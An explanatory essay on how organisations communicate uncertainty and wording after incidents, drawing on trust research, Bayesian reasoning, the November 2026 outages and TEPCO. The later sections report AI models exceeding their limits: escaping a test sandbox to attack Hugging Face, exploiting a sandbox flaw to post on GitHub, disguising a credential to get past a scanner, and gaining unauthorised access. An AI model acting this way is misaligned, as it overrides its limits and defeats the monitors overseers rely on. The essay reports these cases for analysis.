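*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies that compared messages with and without uncertainty. On average, expressing uncertainty had no effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies individually found no effect.

That is reassuring, but the studies have weaknesses. *How to reliably report uncertain data. A scientific meta-analysis* (2026), a summary of the work in the media magazine Reporterzy.info, says that in 18 of the 28 studies the supposedly certain message already contained a hint of doubt, such as "about" or "maybe". This made the two messages more alike and could hide a real difference. Dries and colleagues found the same null result when they kept only the seven studies without major flaws of this kind, but seven studies could easily miss a small effect. Nearly all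 the experiments used invented messages, and nearly all measured trust immediately after reading, so they missed any benefit that appears only when the news gets worse. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes one experiment that did measure trust later. In it, trust fell less after bad news if the speaker had admitted uncertainty at the start.

Opposite reactions can also average out to zero. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) first asked 601 Americans how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. Participants then read either that the vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis, or that they were not. Half the messages admitted uncertainty and gave a reason for it. In another experiment with the same design, 1,001 Americans read about whether hurricanes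 had become more frequent.

Readers who already agreed with the evidence trusted the message less when it admitted uncertainty. Readers who doubted the evidence trusted it more. For the hurricane experiment, the results fit this equation, leaving out the constant:

trust = 0.02U + 0.50C − 0.40(U × C).

*U* is 1 if the message admits uncertainty and 0 if it does not. *C* measures how well the evidence fits what the reader already believed, in standard deviations from the average. Admitting uncertainty changes trust in the information by 0.02 − 0.40 = −0.38 for a reader one standard deviation above average on *C*, and by 0.02 + 0.40 = +0.42 for a reader one standard deviation below. The admission reduces the slope of trust on *C* from 0.50 to 0.10, so trust depends much less on how well the evidence fits prior belief. Trust in the source followed nearly the same pattern.

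If the same holds for AI incidents, a company that reports no sign of stolen data could gain credibility with its critics by adding that its engineers have checked only half the logs, but lose some with loyal customers who would have believed the report anyway. Those customers' doubt would be justified, since the unchecked logs could still contain evidence of theft.

This finding needs some caution. In the vaccine experiment, the pattern was clear only for the message that reported no link. Van der Bles and her colleagues looked for a similar pattern in their experiment on immigration figures, but people's views on immigration made no difference to how they responded to the uncertainty. Dries and colleagues suspect that those messages were not controversial enough for the pattern to appear. That is plausible, because most readers have little reason to dispute an unemployment or migration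 figure, while a claim about vaccine safety contradicts what many people firmly believe. News that an AI system has attacked a company is probably closer to the vaccine case.

### When openness costs something else

People may keep trusting a speaker but still not do what the speaker wants. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes that compared vague messages about a vaccine with messages that disclosed its good or bad features. Disclosing bad features made people less willing to accept the vaccine but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to accept the vaccine. It also lowered trust and led more people to endorse conspiracy theories.

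The experiments give companies little reason to expect a vague notice to keep customers, since vagueness lost trust without gaining acceptance. The results are also a reason not to promise companies that openness has no downside. If the pharmacy announces that 90 patients missed doses, some customers will go elsewhere, and they may be right to do so. If a company judges its notice only by how many customers stay, it will count a well-informed decision to leave as a failure of communication.

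Petersen and colleagues, however, studied the disclosure of known drawbacks, such as a vaccine's side effects, which people can weigh. A company that says "We do not know why our agent did this" leaves people to guess. The result is therefore better evidence for disclosing the harm an incident has done than for announcing that its cause is unknown.

A survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines is consistent with these findings. According to *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35 percent of them said that official communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 61 percent felt that key information had been missing, including information about uncertainties. This is weaker evidence, because people are not always good judges of what changed their minds, and someone who already distrusts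 vaccines has a reason to blame the authorities.

### Would it be the same for an AI incident?

In the experiments by van der Bles, Kerr, Petersen, Dries and their colleagues, the speaker was never an AI company and never had to explain harm it might have caused. The summary of the 28 pooled studies lists scientists, government bodies and newsrooms as speakers, along with many messages that had no named author, but it lists no companies. Applying the results to an AI developer is therefore a matter of judgement.

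The evidence on ranges applies best, because parts of an incident can be expressed in numbers. On its second day, the pharmacy could say that between 60 and 150 patients had probably missed doses, if someone had worked out those limits from its records. The cause can't be given as a range. "We do not know why the agent deleted the orders" is a purely verbal admission, the form that did worst in the experiments. But the harm there was mostly to trust in a number that readers had just seen. A company that offers no explanation mainly risks its reputation for competence, since readers have no explanation to distrust.

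Small differences in wording may matter, and people seem to object less to doubt when the speaker presents it as a normal stage of finding out. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a speaker less after a statement like "We are not exactly sure how effective" a flu vaccine will be. In another, participants' trust in the source did not change when they read that an estimate of national income was "likely to be revised as updated information becomes available". Gustafson and Rice mention focus groups in which people readily accepted that information was the "best available at present, but things may change in the future". These were separate studies on different topics, so the comparison is only suggestive.

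The bigger difference is that a company may be at fault and face lawsuits, so it has much more to gain from not knowing things than a statistician has from being vague about unemployment. *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty* cites qualitative research suggesting that, where trust is already low, people may see an admission of uncertainty as an attempt to avoid accountability. It also cites a finding that people accept uncertainty more readily when it comes from the scientific process than from government inaction. For the pharmacy, "we do not know yet because we started reading the logs this morning" would probably damage trust less than "we do not know because we had switched off logging".

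In the second case customers would be right to trust the pharmacy less. Kerr and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the speaker, from trust, which other people decide to give. Most advice on communication aims at trust. But if a company is at fault for not knowing the cause and hides this to keep people's trust, it misleads them about how careful it was. An experiment on AI incidents would need to separate these cases by telling some readers why the cause is unknown, then checking whether any loss of trust is justified.

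The experiments also differ from an incident of unknown cause because their participants saw a real figure, either with or without its margin of error. On the first day of an incident, the company has no explanation to give, with or without caveats, so its alternatives to admitting uncertainty are to guess or to say nothing about the cause. Even if saying "we do not know" earns less trust than a confident explanation would, that does not justify inventing one.

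### Does admitting ignorance cause panic?

Officials and companies sometimes defend silence by arguing that people who hear "we do not know" will imagine the worst and do something harmful, such as hoarding medicine or closing their accounts.

The experiments offer some evidence against this. Van der Bles and her colleagues asked people how the information made them feel, and admitting uncertainty made no significant difference, either online or among the BBC's readers. But few people would panic over an unemployment figure anyway, and the researchers say that a more emotional topic, such as someone's own health, might produce stronger reactions.

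Some of the studies in Gustafson and Rice's review dealt with health and safety, with mixed results. In a study of 240 people, giving a range for cancer risk increased worry but did not make people think the risk was higher. In another, of 1,474 people, disagreement over mammography led to more negative feelings. However, in a study of 1,082 people, reports that included the limits of cancer research made readers less fatalistic about cancer. The study most like a public incident was about the safety of tap water. Its 434 participants were more willing to follow the advice when the message admitted gaps in knowledge, while a message about disagreement lowered their trust in the source.

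Worry is milder than panic, and all of these people were reading a text that researchers had given them. A rush on a pharmacy builds when people see others queueing, which an on-screen survey cannot reproduce. Severe incidents could therefore still cause panic, but a company's own nervousness is not enough evidence to justify silence.

Silence and reassurance carry risks too. According to *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty*, people are more likely to mistrust a claim of absolute safety than an admission of uncertainty. Silence also doesn't stop people from guessing. When Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and others had a series of outages in mid-November 2026, many people blamed AI or attackers.

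Some worry is also useful. Users who felt no concern about the Hugging Face intrusion would have had little reason to follow the company's advice to replace their access tokens.

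## What do readers learn from "no evidence" and "98 percent certain"?

"We have found no evidence of an attack" can mean that investigators searched thoroughly and found nothing, or that nobody has looked. The sentence is true either way, but only a thorough search gives readers much reason to relax. A percentage such as "98 percent certain" sounds more exact but can be just as ambiguous, because a speaker can reach it by checking carefully or by assuming from the outset that attacks are rare.

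### What an empty search should change

Suppose the pharmacy's customers ask whether the agent also sent patient records outside the company. Before searching the logs, the engineers estimate a probability *p* that it did. If records did leave, the search would reveal it with probability *d*. Assume for simplicity that the search never raises a false alarm.

An empty search can then come about in two ways. Either records left and the engineers missed the traces, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or no records left, which has probability 1 − *p*. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that records left even though the engineers found nothing is the share of missed leaks in that total:

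P(records left | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

Let *p*, the probability of a leak before any search, be 0.20. If a search that would catch 30 percent of leaks finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.14 / 0.94, or about 15 percent. If a search that would catch 95 percent finds nothing, it falls to 0.01 / 0.81, or about 1 percent. If nobody has looked, *d* is zero and the probability stays at 20 percent. The pharmacy could truthfully publish the same sentence in all three situations: "We have found no evidence that patient records left our systems."

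The value of *d* depends on how much the engineers searched and how good their method is. If logs survive for half the servers, and the method would notice 60 percent of leaks from a server with logs, then *d* = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Running the same search again adds almost nothing. Recovering the other half of the logs would double *d*, and if searching them also turned up nothing, the probability of a leak would fall to about 9 percent. The value of *d* is also much lower for an intruder who deletes logs than for a careless one, so finding nothing can be good evidence against a clumsy attack but poor evidence against a skilled one.

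Few companies could honestly estimate *d*, but readers can manage without it if they know what the engineers searched and how well. The pharmacy could write: "We have checked outgoing traffic from 12 of our 24 servers and found no sign that patient records left. The other 12 kept no logs, and our check could miss small transfers." Hugging Face's July notice at least distinguished two levels of assurance by using "no evidence of tampering" for one finding and "verified clean" for another.

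### How people read the phrase

An argument from ignorance concludes that X is false because nobody has shown that X is true. Textbooks traditionally list it among the fallacies, but the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn argued in *A Bayesian Approach to the Argument from Ignorance* (2004) that its strength depends on what people believed beforehand and how likely the tests were to reveal X if it were true. In their experiment, people read short dialogues about whether a drug had side effects and found the claim that it had none more convincing when the speaker cited fifty experiments rather than one.

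This suggests that ordinary readers can take the quality of a search into account if someone tells them about it. But Oaksford and Hahn's participants knew how many experiments there had been. Incident notices often leave out such detail, and many readers will assume that a company would not mention a lack of evidence unless it had looked hard. That assumption is an implicature, and the company may not have looked at all.

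Two World Health Organization (WHO) statements in 2020 show how "no evidence" can falsely reassure people or needlessly alarm them. In January the WHO passed on a preliminary finding by the Chinese authorities of "no clear evidence" that the new coronavirus spread between people. The virus was spreading between people, but investigators had had only a few weeks to detect this. In April a WHO brief stated that there was "no evidence" that people who had recovered from COVID-19 were protected against catching it again. Researchers had had little time to study reinfection, but the statement alarmed people who took it to mean that recovery gave no protection. The WHO soon clarified that it expected most infected people to gain some protection.

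Doctors have the same problem when they talk to patients. In *EBM's Six Dangerous Words* (2013), the physician R. Scott Braithwaite objected to the phrase "there is no evidence to suggest" because his colleagues used it both for treatments that trials had shown to be useless and for treatments that nobody had tested properly. He wanted them to say which they meant.

### What a probability commits a speaker to

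A speaker who has searched well may want to go further and say that an attack is "highly unlikely", or that a software fault is "very likely" to blame. Such phrases commit the speaker to little unless someone has defined them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the US intelligence agencies define them differently. The US definitions are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015), the standard for written intelligence analysis.

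| Phrase | IPCC | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 66 to 100 percent | 55 to 80 percent |
| Very likely | 90 to 100 percent | 80 to 95 percent |
| Strongest term | "Virtually certain": 99 to 100 percent | "Almost certain": 95 to 99 percent |

Readers do not always use a published definition. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports an experiment in which people read sentences from the panel's reports and said what probability each phrase conveyed. Their answers varied widely, partly with their views on climate change, and were on average closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. Answers were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numbers beside the words. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues,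 2014) reports the same pattern across 24 countries and 17 languages. A company that calls a leak "very unlikely" may therefore worry its customers more than it means to, and should add the probability range it has in mind.

A bare percentage avoids this problem but raises others. Someone who says "98 percent" on fifty separate occasions should be wrong about once, so no single event can show whether the figure was right. The figure also doesn't show how the speaker reached it. A speaker who believes that one outage in fifty is an attack can say they are "98 percent certain" there was no attack before anyone has checked the logs. If they start at 20 percent instead, they can say so only after a search finds nothing, and that search must have had about a 92 percent chance of detecting an attack (*d* ≈ 0.92).

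Directive 203 deals with part of this by separating how likely an event is from how much confidence analysts have in the evidence and reasoning behind their judgement. This is similar to the distinction between direct and indirect uncertainty described earlier. Analysts may not combine the two in one sentence. "I am 98 percent confident" blurs them, so listeners cannot tell whether the speaker has examined strong evidence or simply feels sure.

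### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, important computer systems in the United States failed on every working day. The Associated Press (AP) article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes seven of these failures. It dates the Microsoft outage to 11 November, but Microsoft's post-incident report (2026) gives 12 November. Some details in the table come from ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) and from a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026).

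| Date | What failed | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365, including Outlook email and Teams | Heavy traffic and reduced server capacity triggered a hidden software defect |
| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) network; the agency grounded all US flights for over four hours | Work to replace copper wire at an Arkansas site flooded an older system with data |
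| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase, with delays at other banks | "A software bug" |
| 16 November | United Airlines, which delayed about 150 flights | A technology failure |
| 17 November | Several Apple services | An internal update |
| 17 November | Sign-in on Marriott's website and app | A technical issue |
| 17 November | A National Security Agency (NSA) network for classified messages | "Scheduled routine maintenance" |

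The grounding was the longest since the attacks of September 2001. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights that weekend, according to The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026). Many people suspected a common cause. Senator Josh Hawley said it would be the greatest coincidence in the history of the world if the outages were unconnected.

### Denials of an attack

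Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, changed his account several times in three days. On 16 November he told Fox News that cybersecurity officials considered the events unrelated, then quoted an unnamed technology expert as saying "I believe it's the SI", the administration's term for AI. The next day he told reporters, "I can tell you 98 percent certainty this isn't a cyberattack" (quoted with a link to Reuters in Tangermann, 2026, *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing*). On 18 November he told a House committee he was "98% confident that this has nothing to do with our adversaries hacking" (AP report in KSL, *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*).

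Mullin had attached the same number to two different claims, one about a "cyberattack", which could come from criminals or disgruntled employees, and one about "our adversaries", which from a security official suggests foreign states. It is also unclear whether the number applied to each outage or to all of them together. If each of the seven independently had a 2 percent chance of being an attack, the chance that at least one was would be 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13 percent. He probably meant the whole series, and probably had not calculated anything. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reported that at the same hearing Christopher Raia, the deputy director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), promised more work "to be 120 percent sure". Officials use numbers like these for emphasis, and listeners should not treat them as measurements.

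Raia's main statement was more useful. He said there was "no indication whatsoever" of malicious activity in any of the incidents, and that the FBI's cyber teams had been involved "from day one". Listeners learned that competent people had been investigating, but not which systems they had examined.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave readers much less information. He told reporters in Manila that the government had "zero evidence or any reason to believe" that criminals, hackers or another country had caused the outages, according to the AP report *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked* (Price and Cooper, 2026). Readers learn no more about the search from "zero evidence" than from "no evidence", although "zero" sounds stronger. *Rubio insists 'zero evidence' that widespread US tech outages, cyberattacks are linked* (Nava, 2026) reports that he also called the failures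 "different in their causation", although he acknowledged that officials knew the reason only in "some cases". Nobody can be sure that two events have different causes while the cause of one is unknown.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chose his words more carefully at the hearing. "Based on what we know today, after a great deal of diligence", he said, these were separate outages associated with maintenance and technical changes. He limited his claim to what was known that day and gave an explanation that others could check. He also said that the outages were not "a coordinated or state-sponsored attack", which does not rule out a lone criminal at one company, although he had made a broader denial on television the day before. The White House's headline from the same day, *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026), left out both the date and the qualifiers.

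The officials' central claim still held on 25 November, when AP reported that the government and five of the affected companies had seen no sign of a cyberattack. The evidence is strongest for Microsoft, which published a detailed account of the fault. Most of the others gave outsiders little more than a short statement. AP also reported that attackers had breached an unclassified system at the Central Intelligence Agency. It did not connect the breach to the outages, so the report does not contradict the denials, but anyone who took them as a general assurance about government networks was mistaken.

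### Denials of a link and of a role for AI

On the published evidence, the outages were "unrelated" in the narrow sense that none set off another and no single culprit was behind them. They may still have had a common background cause, and Clayton himself proposed one. He told the committee that organisations were patching and upgrading their systems at an increasing rate because of advances in computing. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that flaws discovered by AI had put "enormous pressure" on companies and agencies to make repairs. Most people would want to know about a shared background cause even if the outages were separate events.

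It is uncertain how many of the seven outages this explanation covers. It fits the NSA best. Clayton told Fox News that agencies had been patching after an October alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and that some systems did "not come back up". AI had helped to find those flaws. The NSA's phrase, "scheduled routine maintenance", did not mention them. The FAA was replacing old wiring, which has no obvious connection with security flaws. JPMorgan Chase's "software bug" and Apple's "internal update" are too vague to show whether patching was involved. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that no one had "fully explained anything", while other analysts found the patching account plausible. Patching is a reasonable hypothesis for the group, but it is an official explanation only for the NSA outage.

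*Microsoft apologizes after major Outlook outage worldwide, blames technical issue* (Cirrone, 2026) reported on 13 November, the second day of the outage, that Microsoft had found no evidence of a cyberattack. Microsoft also said that AI agents were not responsible, according to an ABC headline of the same date that appears in *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (Leib, 2026). Microsoft made both statements before it sent customers its preliminary report on 15 November.

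That report supports both denials. The Next Web's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July update defect* (2026) describes a sequence of failures that includes no AI agent. A July update contained a fault that made busy servers freeze. Microsoft's tests had missed it because they concentrated on weaker machines, where the fault was less severe. On the day of the outage, traffic from Teams moved to servers that had already lost nearly 14 percent of their capacity. As each server froze, its traffic moved to the next one, and within two hours more than 80 percent had stopped responding.

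But "AI did not cause the outage" can mean several things. It could deny that an agent changed a setting that day, that an AI tool wrote the faulty code, or that Microsoft needed the July update because AI had found a flaw. Microsoft's statement that the outage did not stem from "AI / agents" plainly denies the first and probably the second. AP noted that the company had not specified what the July update was for, so readers could not tell whether a flaw found by AI had prompted it.

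Futurism, which published Tangermann's article, made the opposite mistake when it ran a headline announcing that banks and the NSA had admitted that AI caused the outages. The underlying claim was that AI had helped find flaws and that organisations' hurried fixes had broken things. Most people who read that AI "caused" an outage will picture an AI system malfunctioning or attacking.

### Rumours and panic buying

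Conspiracy theories spread throughout the week. Laura Loomer, an activist who supports President Trump, called the outages "very clearly a coordinated cyber attack" and offered no evidence. Someone fabricated a statement in which the head of JPMorgan Chase seemed to blame North Korean and Russian hackers.

Some of this traffic was probably automated. *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the monitoring firm PeakMetrics analysed posts about six outages and classed about 30 percent of the conspiratorial ones as coming from suspected bots. The share ranged from 26 percent for Microsoft to 34 percent for Workday, a business software company that had an outage on 13 November. Suspected bots also wrote 27 percent of the other posts about Workday, so they were only somewhat more common among the conspiratorial ones. Most of the conspiratorial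 posts across the six outages came from accounts the firm did not suspect. It used software to identify both the bots and the conspiracy theories, and the software can misclassify either.

PeakMetrics also found that speculative posts about the Microsoft outage nearly tripled on the second day, when almost one post in five offered an alternative explanation. Sabin concludes that conspiracy theories could spread more easily the longer an outage went on without a clear explanation. That is plausible, but a longer outage also annoys more people and attracts more news coverage. Nobody compared people who had heard different official statements, so the data cannot show that vague or overconfident wording caused the rumours, or that better wording would have stopped them.

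The panic buying is even harder to blame on official statements. Costco's finance chief said that customers had begun buying more rice, water, generators and batteries towards the end of October, "seemingly in response to a variety of concerns on social media", according to Inland News Today's *Costco shoppers panic-buy water, generators after freak outages* (2026). That was about two weeks before Microsoft's servers failed. The outages may well have added to the rush, and headlines such as CBS News' *Costco sees surge in panic buying after string of tech outages* (2026) linked the two. By Sunday 15 November, two days before Mullin gave his 98 percent figure, Costco's website had sold out of 21 of its 26 most expensive generators.

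## Does softened wording change how serious an event seems?

In experiments, people judge an action more leniently when they read a milder term for it, and most do not consider the milder term a lie. A company can therefore make an AI incident seem less serious without stating anything false, for example by using a euphemism, as when a pharmacy writes "data issue" instead of "deleted orders".

### Experiments on milder terms

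*Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021) reports four studies with 1,906 people in the United States. Participants read short statements that used either an agreeable or a disagreeable term for the same act. In one pair, Emily worked at "a meat processing plant" or at "a slaughterhouse". Other pairs contrasted "enhanced interrogation" with "torture" and "neutralizing" with "killing".

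In the first two studies described in Kara-Yakoubian (2021), *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*, participants rated how far they agreed with an action, how true and how deceptive a statement about it was, and whether the statement was strictly speaking a lie. They approved more of the action when they read the agreeable term, but they rated both versions of the statement as largely truthful and easily told them apart from lies. In the third study, participants rated speakers who used either kind of term far better than liars on trustworthiness, moral character and how much criticism they deserved.

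But a comparison with liars doesn't show that a euphemism is as good for a speaker's reputation as plain language. In a 2022 summary of the same work, Walker and colleagues concluded that a careful speaker avoids "many of the reputational costs" of lying, so the speaker's reputation may still suffer somewhat.

The fourth study tested whether vagueness explains the effect. When participants also received factual information about the event, the choice of term still mattered, but less. Part of the effect therefore probably comes from readers making sensible guesses about what a vague term means. A reader told only that someone works at a "meat processing plant" can't rule out that the person packs sausages all day. The effect that remains when everyone has the same facts is harder to defend. The researchers do not know what causes it but suggest that milder terms may arouse fewer bad feelings.

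Wording probably matters most in the first notice after an incident, because readers have little else to go on. If a pharmacy announces "a data issue affecting some orders", customers may imagine a display error. They are less likely to if the pharmacy adds in the same notice that 2,300 orders vanished and 90 patients missed doses.

*Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments* (Stanley and Neck, 2025) reports studies of bribery and fraud with 3,081 people in total. Euphemistic labels made the wrongdoing seem less severe and reduced people's wish to punish it. Having participants translate the label back into plain language weakened the effect, but they still judged the offence more leniently than people who had read the plain term from the start. A journalist who translates a company's phrase the next day may therefore not fully correct the first impression.

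Walker's (2023) dissertation, *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, which reports eight experiments with 4,828 participants, extended the research to politics. Democrats and Republicans trusted a speaker more for using their own side's phrase, such as "expand voting rights" or "reduce election security", than for describing the same policy neutrally. They distrusted speakers who used the other side's phrase. If opinion about AI divides in a similar way, a company that chooses neutral words may earn less trust from each side than it would by using that side's wording.

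None of these experiments involved an AI incident. Walker's participants judged deliberate acts by fictional people, without knowing who had described the acts. A company's customers know who wrote its notice and can guess what the company wants them to think, so softened wording could affect them less. Walker's participants also never found out later that the speaker had known something worse, so a real case is more useful for showing how people react when they do.

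### TEPCO and "meltdown"

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima No. 1 nuclear plant in Japan, and the fuel in three reactors melted. For two months the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), described the reactors as having "core damage". The Asahi Shimbun's *TEPCO head blamed for late mention of ‘meltdown’* reports that on 14 March, three days after the earthquake, TEPCO told the authorities that a computer simulation put the damage at 25 to 55 percent of the fuel. Its own manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5 percent. TEPCO began using the word "meltdown" in May, after another simulation indicated that the fuel in one reactor had almost entirely melted.

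In 2016, three lawyers commissioned by TEPCO found that Masataka Shimizu, its president in 2011, had told his deputy, Sakae Muto, not to use the word "meltdown". Until then, Muto had been speaking of a "possibility of meltdown". A video of a news conference on 14 March 2011 shows an official hurrying over to Muto with a memo and whispering that the prime minister's office had forbidden the term. The lawyers interviewed 70 current and former TEPCO officials but never found the memo.

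The Japan Times (2016) reported that investigators thought it "highly likely" that the government had put pressure on Shimizu. They had no direct evidence and had not interviewed anyone in government. Naoto Kan, the prime minister at the time, denied giving any such instruction. The reluctance to speak of meltdowns extended beyond TEPCO. Two spokesmen for the nuclear regulator lost that role within two days of the earthquake after suggesting that meltdowns had occurred.

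The lawyers found that TEPCO had broken no law, and their leader, Yasuhisa Tanaka, did not believe there had been a cover-up. TEPCO's new president, Naomi Hirose, judged the company more harshly, telling reporters five days later, "I would say it was a coverup," according to The Toronto Star's *Japanese utility admits to ‘coverup’ during Fukushima nuclear meltdown* (2016). An editorial in The Asahi Shimbun called the affair "an unpardonable breach of trust". TEPCO had made matters worse by maintaining that it had no internal criteria for a meltdown and by removing the definition from its revised manual.

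These reactions show that the wording hurt TEPCO's credibility, but not by how much, because the disaster itself had already given people many reasons to distrust the company. "Core damage" was literally true, and like the statements in Walker's experiments, it could pass as honest until people learned what TEPCO had known. The harm from the wording came five years later, and Hirose had to apologise for a decision made under someone else. In its written apology, TEPCO (2016) attributed the failure to its "previous leadership".

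### Words for not seeing and not stopping

Loss of oversight means that the people responsible for an AI system cannot see what it is doing, or do not notice in time to act. Loss of control means that the system acts against the limits set for it and the people responsible do not, or cannot, stop it. The pharmacy lost oversight if nobody was watching when its agent deleted the orders. If a manager had watched it happen but the stop button had not worked, the pharmacy would have lost control but not oversight.

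OpenAI used neither term in its statement of 21 July 2026 on the Hugging Face intrusion. The table compares three phrases from that statement, and the common phrase "unexpected behaviour", with sentences OpenAI could have written that day from facts its staff already had.

| Phrase | What a reader may not learn from it | A plainer sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "Security incident" | Who attacked whom | Models we were testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. |
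| "Anomalous activity" | Who failed to notice, and for how long | We did not realise that our models had attacked Hugging Face until a week after it had shut them out. |
| "Unexpected behaviour" | What the system did and which limit it crossed | Our models got onto the internet from a test environment that did not allow it, and we did not stop them in time. |
| "Partner to address" | How the two companies became involved | Our models attacked Hugging Face, and we are now investigating together. |

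OpenAI headlined its statement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". It was blunter in the body, where it named its models as the source, mentioned stolen credentials and called the event "unprecedented", but many people see only a headline.

Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" (Combs, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). She objected to the idea of a "partnership", a word OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also used when he thanked Hugging Face. In her account, Hugging Face had caught someone using bots to exploit its security flaws, and that someone turned out to be OpenAI.

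In OpenAI's defence, the two companies were working together by then, and Hugging Face's chief executive had praised the cooperation. But "partner" describes the response, while people reading a headline want to know about the event. The website NeuronFeed wrongly told readers that the breach had happened while the two companies "were conducting joint evaluation work", although Hugging Face had no part in the test. One careless article does not show how most people read the headline, but the wording makes this mistake easy.

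Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for the regulation of technology companies, made a different complaint. If a chemical company announced that an especially potent product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood, he argued, people would demand transparency, accountability and better safeguards rather than marvel at the chemistry. The problem he identified is not simply euphemism, since OpenAI's phrase "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" is hardly mild. A company can make its product sound formidable and its own failure sound minor in the same announcement.

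The information about capabilities is still relevant under this comparison. Emergency crews need to know how corrosive a chemical is, and OpenAI said it was publishing early partly to help defenders understand what models could now do. Readers needed both that information and an account of the failed containment. The next section discusses whether talk of "rogue" models also shifts blame away from a company.

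Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI hacking, rewrote OpenAI's statement "without cybersecurity jargon". His version begins, "Our AI model tried really hard to hack out of its sandbox". He explained that a sandbox is a computer with no internet access, and replaced "zero-day vulnerability" with previously unknown software bugs. Unlike euphemism, jargon keeps its full meaning for experts, but ordinary readers may miss the whole point.

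Simplified wording can also mislead. "No internet access" is slightly too strong, because the models could reach a service for downloading software. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute pointed out that this connection meant the environment was never truly sealed off, according to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. Plain wording can also leave out a loss of oversight as easily as technical wording can. In the passage that Combs quotes, Ladish describes only what the model did, so a reader learns how it got out but not that OpenAI failed to notice.

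### How OpenAI and Anthropic described other cases

On 20 July, the day before its statement on Hugging Face, OpenAI described a separate case of a model exceeding its limits. The summary at the top of *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company "paused access" after "unwanted actions" and "novel failures". Someone who read only the summary might think the model had given poor answers.

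The main text is much more specific. OpenAI had told the model to post the results of one task only on the company's internal Slack. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly on GitHub, because the task's own instructions said to. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential to look for other systems' solutions. The model split the credential into two disguised fragments, put them back together later, and explained openly that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

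With this much detail, readers can form their own view of what "unwanted" means and dispute OpenAI's labels. For example, OpenAI judged one incident to be of "low severity" even though the model had issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out.

Where OpenAI put the details also matters. It said limited, monitored use had let it find the problems, and it closed the GitHub post quickly. It mentioned only in a footnote that other people had already copied the method and that six later record-setting entries cited the post. Staff noticed what the model did too late to keep the results private.

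OpenAI described the deployment as "paused", while Booth wrote that the company had "shut down" the deployment. The milder word was more accurate because OpenAI restored limited access after adding safeguards.

Booth also mentions a case that Anthropic disclosed in April 2026. In his retelling, a researcher having lunch in a park received an email from the company's Mythos model, which is how the company realised the model had gained unauthorised access. Because this is a paraphrase, it doesn't show how soft or blunt Anthropic's own wording was. It includes how the researcher found out, which the phrase "unauthorised access" alone would have concealed. But it omits what the researcher had asked the model to do, which readers would need to know before deciding how far the model had exceeded its limits.

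The useful parts of both accounts are the small facts, such as the hour spent looking for a flaw or the email in the park. OpenAI could have moved two or three of them into its summary without adding much length.

### When "loss of control" is too strong

A company can also mislead people by choosing a term that is too dramatic. "Loss of control" carries this risk because specialists use it for very different things. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, defines it broadly as "a state in which an AI system diverges from authorized constraints", which would include posting results on GitHub instead of Slack. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) uses it for something much more serious: a system operating outside any human's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

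In *Reframing AI loss of control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that the term "loss of control" needs a clearer definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research, offers a graded one based on severity and persistence. Severity covers how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. Apollo Research names the three resulting degrees "deviation", "bounded" loss of control and "strict" loss of control.

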